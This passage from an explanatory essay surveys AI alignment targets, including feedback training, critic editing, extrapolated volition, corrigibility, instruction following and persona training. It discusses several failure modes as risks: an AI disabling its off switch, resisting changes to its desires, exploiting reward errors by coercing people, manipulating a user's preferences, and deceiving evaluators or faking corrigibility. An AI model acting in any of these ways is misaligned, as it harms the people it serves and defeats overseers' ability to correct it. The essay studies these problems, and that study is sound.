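The window is narrower if the system's concept of values is loose. If that concept disagreed with one rating in 10 instead of one in 100, the limits in the last column would fall to about 200 and 4,300. They would fall by the same amount if the system already had a good model of how Ruth answers questions, so that the form-filling rule needed only 5 extra bits. Any system able to deceive her would have such a model, so the ability that was supposed to guarantee a representation of her values also makes it harder for training to select that representation.

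Wentworth acknowledges that the window may not exist. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. Developers might try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, but this selects for systems that look good. If 15 of 20 attempts visibly failed, two succeeded and three only appeared to succeed, developers would keep five systems, three of them bad. Wentworth considers this the most likely way to fail, even if no system deceives anyone intentionally.

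He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the system has a simple representation of values. He puts the chance of such a representation at 70%, so the combined chance is 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10%. He suggests perhaps half that for alignment that lasts as AIs design their successors.

He later clarified that he had mainly meant the inputs to human values, which makes the 70% an unreliable starting point. If only the inputs have simple representations, the system also has to learn from the feedback how much people care about each one. That would take more data, which makes it easier for the system to learn the form-filling rule.

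Current systems give some support to the idea that learned concepts make feedback more effective. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* describes training on human feedback as pointing to parts of what a language model has learned. A limited number of human judgements generalise remarkably well because the model's concepts are already fairly well formed. But Herd doesn't think this method is promising by itself.

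Success would be very valuable, because an AI that was really pursuing human values could help design a successor with the same aim. An AI that only tried to look good might design a successor that was even better at looking good. Wentworth warns that we couldn't be sure which kind we had.

### Giving a concept a high value

Byrnes's plan is for a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. One part of it produces thoughts, and another, the *critic*, rates how appealing each thought is. As a rough model, he supposes that the critic combines its ratings of the concepts in a thought:

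appeal = Σ_c w_c · v_c,

where *v_c* is the critic's rating of concept *c*, and *w_c* is how strongly the thought involves that concept.

He compares the plan to what might happen if someone you admired enormously told you that the moon was wonderful. You might start to like the moon, and then also like moon posters, astronaut training and plans to stop a villain from blowing the moon up. Engineers would try to give an AI a similar enthusiasm for human flourishing:

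1. They train the AI until it understands the concept, but stop before it can resist them.
2. They record what is active inside it while it watches, for example, a video of someone talking about human flourishing.
3. They check that they have found the right concept, rather than the concept of someone saying those words.
4. They edit the critic to give the concept a very high rating, and limit later changes to the AI's desires.

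Suppose they set the rating of flourishing to 100 and every other rating to 0. If the thought of driving Ruth to see her friends involves flourishing with a weight of 0.5, its appeal is 50. The thought of polishing her spoons, with a weight of 0.05, has an appeal of 5.

The assistant would not want to recharge its own battery unless it thought of recharging as a way to help people. Byrnes therefore suggests letting it come to value useful steps somewhat for their own sake. It might then pursue those steps at the expense of flourishing, though he hopes it would still rate them lower than flourishing.

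He doesn't expect the AI to trick itself into believing that everyone is flourishing. It would have to plan the trick first, and its critic would rate that plan using the AI's current desires. In the same way, someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper disc on the ceiling was the moon.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) explains a more general difficulty. Such an AI would keep improving its picture of the world and adjusting its desires to match the rewards it receives. If it adjusts its desires for too long, it learns to exploit mistakes in the rewards. For instance, it might kidnap people's families to make them give good feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. If it stops adjusting them early, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting, it has to apply its old desires to situations that nobody prepared it for.

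Byrnes's plan and Wentworth's rewiring are both at the extreme under-sculpted end, because they insert a desire and then prevent or limit further changes. This would be fairly safe with a tight concept, which would keep applying to the same things as the AI learned more. If the concept were loose, the AI would need more guidance as new cases arose, but the engineers would have turned off the process that could provide it.

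The AI might also act on its own to prevent changes to its desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. That would help if the engineers had chosen a good target, but it would make a bad target harder to correct.

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since he published it in 2023. In *My AGI safety research*, a review from the end of 2025, he says the plan clashes with continuous learning and with the need to extend concepts to new cases. He is also unnerved that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

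Byrnes's main alternative is to give an AI something like human social drives, such as compassion. People learn compassion around other people, and they don't usually unlearn it when they're alone. So their desires keep changing in some situations but not in others, which may avoid some of the problems at either extreme. Byrnes worries, however, that these drives may only work well in a creature that runs at human speed and lives in a society where no one is too powerful. He considers them in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* for a world where attempts to pause AI have already failed.

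### Asking for what people would want

Developers could give a system a way to work out human values instead of giving it the content of those values. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, summarises it as the conclusions people would reach if they were "somewhat smarter", knew more and had spent longer growing up together.

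The system would need three things:

1. a way to identify the people whose wishes count;
2. a model of how those wishes would change under the stated improvements;
3. a goal of acting on the result.

For Ruth's brother Frank, the target would then be his reflective values, not his habit of buying cigarettes each morning. The follow-up calls such a description a compressed pointer, because a system can aim to cooperate with people before it knows much about what they want.

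This requires that the result not depend too much on the details of the procedure, but human values don't have to be a tight category at the start. For example, "somewhat smarter" could mean a drug that sharpens Frank's memory or a thousand years of study. If he would decide to quit smoking in either case, the vagueness is harmless. If he would quit in one case and keep smoking in the other, someone has to choose between the two meanings.

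Byrnes wouldn't use extrapolated volition in his own plan because he associates the phrase mostly with philosophical essays and thought experiments, and he has no idea what the result would look like. An AI that judged plans by how well they matched this concept might have little basis for its judgments. Extrapolated volition makes more sense for a system that can carry out a definition step by step.

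Even then, the system might try to change people's values. Suppose Ruth wants to see her daughter every day, but the assistant can only arrange a weekly visit. If it scores plans by whatever she ends up wanting, it might get a higher score by persuading her to prefer television. If it scores them only by what she wants today, it can't respond when she changes her mind for good reasons. Its developers could tell it to ignore changes that it caused by manipulation, but they would then have to distinguish manipulation from helpful advice.

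The follow-up also discusses depression, which people treat as one thing although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. We might trust an expert psychiatrist more than ourselves to judge how depressed we are. The essay suggests that an AI should likewise use models that, by our own standards, track the things we care about more accurately than ours do. Making the AI agree with our estimates instead would give it a reason to fool us. This approach helps more when people have a good idea of what makes an estimate better, as they often do for depression, than when they don't, as with a patient in a persistent vegetative state.

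### Whether corrigibility is tighter

Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, looks like a much smaller target than human values. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal in *Corrigibility as Singular Target*.

A system that lets people switch it off is harder to specify than it looks. Suppose Ruth's AI assistant gets a score of 100 for finishing a task and 0 if she switches it off, and there is a 20% chance that she will. Leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 80, while disabling it guarantees 100. If the designers also give the assistant 100 for being switched off, it no longer gains by disabling the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either. If they give it 110 for being switched off, it will try to get itself switched off.

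Researchers at MIRI showed that some simple requirements for corrigibility conflict with maximising expected utility. Wentworth later re-examined their results and found them unimpressive, because they mostly showed that a few quick fixes had failed. He thought they had found only one real obstacle, and not a large one: an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it has learned enough.

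He came to prefer corrigibility as a target partly because it would let people try again. Suppose an AI's target is 5% wrong, but the AI lets people correct it, and each correction halves the error. After five corrections, the error is below 0.2%. An AI that resisted correction would still be 5% wrong. But this works only if the AI reliably accepts correction. If it had a 10% chance of resisting each time, it would have only a 59% chance of accepting all five.

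He also liked Yudkowsky's suggestion that corrigibility may have a simple core, the same whether aliens build an AI or one AI builds another. Wentworth's guess is that the builder and the new AI should act together as a single optimiser of the builder's goals. If corrigibility is mathematically simple in this way, engineers could much more easily check that they had found the right concept inside a system.

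Yudkowsky nevertheless says that corrigibility is itself a reflective concept, so what counts as corrigible depends on the mind using the concept. This seems truer of some parts of corrigibility than of others.

| What we might require of Ruth's assistant | What decides whether it has complied | How tight this is |
|---|---|---|
| Its off switch works | Whether it stops when she presses the switch | Very tight |
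| It leaves no copy of itself running | What counts as a copy | Fairly tight for exact copies, looser for altered ones |
| It tells her whatever she needs to know to decide | What Ruth knows, understands and cares about | Loose |
| It doesn't manipulate her decision | The difference between informing Ruth and manipulating her | Loose |

An assistant that met only the first two requirements could still persuade Ruth never to press the switch. The tight parts therefore protect much less against a superintelligent system than against a weak one.

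The earlier answer to Yudkowsky applies here too, since a system that predicts Ruth has reason to model what she would regard as manipulation. It might have the concept, but its engineers would still have to connect it to the system's goals. Byrnes points out that his method is harder to apply to corrigibility. Engineers can find the concept of flourishing by showing the AI other people, but to find "I am being corrigible", they have to observe the AI when it is being sincerely corrigible. An AI that was only pretending would look the same from the outside.

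One participant in these discussions doubted that corrigibility was an easier target than human values. He argued that an AI that follows orders as intended has to understand many unstated wishes, such as the wish that it not take an instruction too far. He asked why people wouldn't just tell an AI that could do this to build a utopia. He thought the alternative, a collection of tricks for limiting damage, was unlikely to form a natural concept.

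Asking for a corrigible assistant carries very different risks from asking for a system that pursues human values. A corrigible assistant can start by repairing Ruth's boiler, and she can inspect the work before giving the assistant anything more important to do. Yudkowsky also suggested to Wentworth that aiming at human values would still involve the mathematical difficulties of corrigibility, because people value being able to correct their machines.

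A comment on *reward function design a starter pack* makes a more technical proposal to transform an AI's goal so that the AI stays useful but allows people to shut it down. The transformation assumes that the AI judges actions by what they would cause (causal decision theory) and that it optimises for its reward. The second assumption may fail if training has given the AI a different goal that happens to earn the same rewards.

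### Following instructions

An even simpler target is to follow instructions. Herd describes a version in which developers give AI agents built from language models their goals in ordinary language. They might tell an agent to make money for its company, but also to do what the head of the company wants and make the world a better place. The agent would use its knowledge of language to work out what those words mean.

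An instruction-following target needs precise concepts of who gives the instructions and what they mean by them. One argument for preferring this target to corrigibility is that an AI can follow instructions with a less complete model of the user's preferences. If Ruth told her assistant to explain important plans and wait for her approval, it would need to know much less about her than an assistant that made the plans alone.

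Much then depends on her instructions, her ability to judge the plans and the assistant's honesty when it explains them. If she asks it to "sort out the garden", it must decide whether digging up her roses is important enough to mention, which again depends on what she cares about. One misjudgment would do little harm if she could stop the work and plant new roses, but it would be much more serious if nobody could undo the plan. Even if an AI follows instructions faithfully, its safety still depends on the person giving them.

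### Describing a character

Developers can also aim a language model at a character with many traits. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) links growing interest in this to OpenAI's model spec and Claude's Constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its AI models to have.

The method relies on what language models learn from text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They therefore recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data. Developers would describe the character they want, reward behaviour that fits it, and expect the model to supply the traits they didn't train directly.

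The intended character's traits must therefore cluster, so that a few of them predict the rest. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in other ways too, which suggests that some such clusters exist, though it is unclear how far they extend.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that studying models' characters, or personas, could help where direct training is difficult. For example, developers may be unable to design tasks on which cheating is impossible, so they will sometimes accidentally reward a model for cheating. A model with a suitable character might generalise well despite this. The organisation also wants to prevent malicious characters, because a powerful AI that is sadistic or spiteful could be much worse than one that is indifferent to people.

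The organisation acknowledges that characters may matter less in very advanced systems. A perfectly rational maximiser's goals, beliefs and way of making decisions would determine its behaviour, so a separate character would have no effect. Superintelligent systems might also have characters too alien for humans to understand intuitively. The organisation describes its research as partly a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

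In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) argues that this approach will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI) even if the persona model is roughly right. He compares a trained model to a betting market in which good predictors of text have grown rich and bad ones have gone broke. A few examples of helpful behaviour can then move money from predictors of rude assistants to predictors of polite ones, which could explain why developers can select a familiar character with little training. But nobody has written about a real superintelligence, so no predictor could have grown rich by predicting one.

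A friendly character wouldn't kick a baby out of the way to reach a coffee machine, because plenty of human writing shows what a friendly person would do. Bostock asks what a virtuous character of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", using invented words for choices that only a superintelligence could understand. The character would have to grow to answer. The system would grow through huge amounts of training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which is very different from how people would choose to grow wiser. He therefore expects it to reach different values, and thinks even small differences would be fatal.

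Readers of his essay made three replies:

- People who made themselves superintelligent would have no model to imitate either, so any comparison should specify how they would do it.
- A system's motives would probably persist as it became more capable, because no sudden moment would arrive when it had to guess how a superintelligence behaves.
- Developers could aim for well-behaved AI researchers of about human ability, who could then work on aligning superintelligence.

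The second reply is good evidence against a sudden change of character, but it doesn't settle Bostock's invented case. An assistant could remain just as kind and still have to decide what kindness required in a situation no human had considered. The third reply is more useful, because a character would have to guide a system only in situations closer to those in human writing. The AI researchers would still face the original problem, and people would have to judge whether their solution was any good.

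Bostock and the persona researchers disagree less than his title suggests. The researchers don't claim that a good character is sufficient for superintelligence, and Bostock accepts that characters explain much of how current models behave.

### Whether training can hit any target

Yudkowsky also doubts whether training can reliably aim a system at a chosen concept, and this doubt would remain even if the concept were tight. For example, the system that produced diamonds in order to calculate more digits of pi earned exactly the same rewards as one with the intended goal.

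The doubt applies most directly to training on feedback and training a character, because both use rewards or examples to select what the system pursues. It also applies to an instruction-following system, unless the system is designed to act on whatever goals its developers write down. Rewiring a planner or editing a critic could avoid much of the difficulty, but only if engineers could identify those parts and change them without side effects.

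Wentworth shares this doubt about training, and says it is why he is less optimistic than many other researchers. But he hopes engineers will aim systems by some other technique, and his clearest example is retargeting the search. He can't be more specific because he expects roughly one more advance as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, before AI takes off.

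Current assistants are some evidence against the doubt, since training has made them helpful in many situations that their developers never tested. The Center on Long-Term Risk says this has been luck so far, and warns that researchers don't understand why models sometimes generalise badly. Good behaviour also doesn't show whether an assistant cares about Ruth or about her ratings. To find out, engineers would need either to test the assistant when Ruth's ratings were wrong, without it realising it was being tested, or to identify its goal by examining its internal workings.
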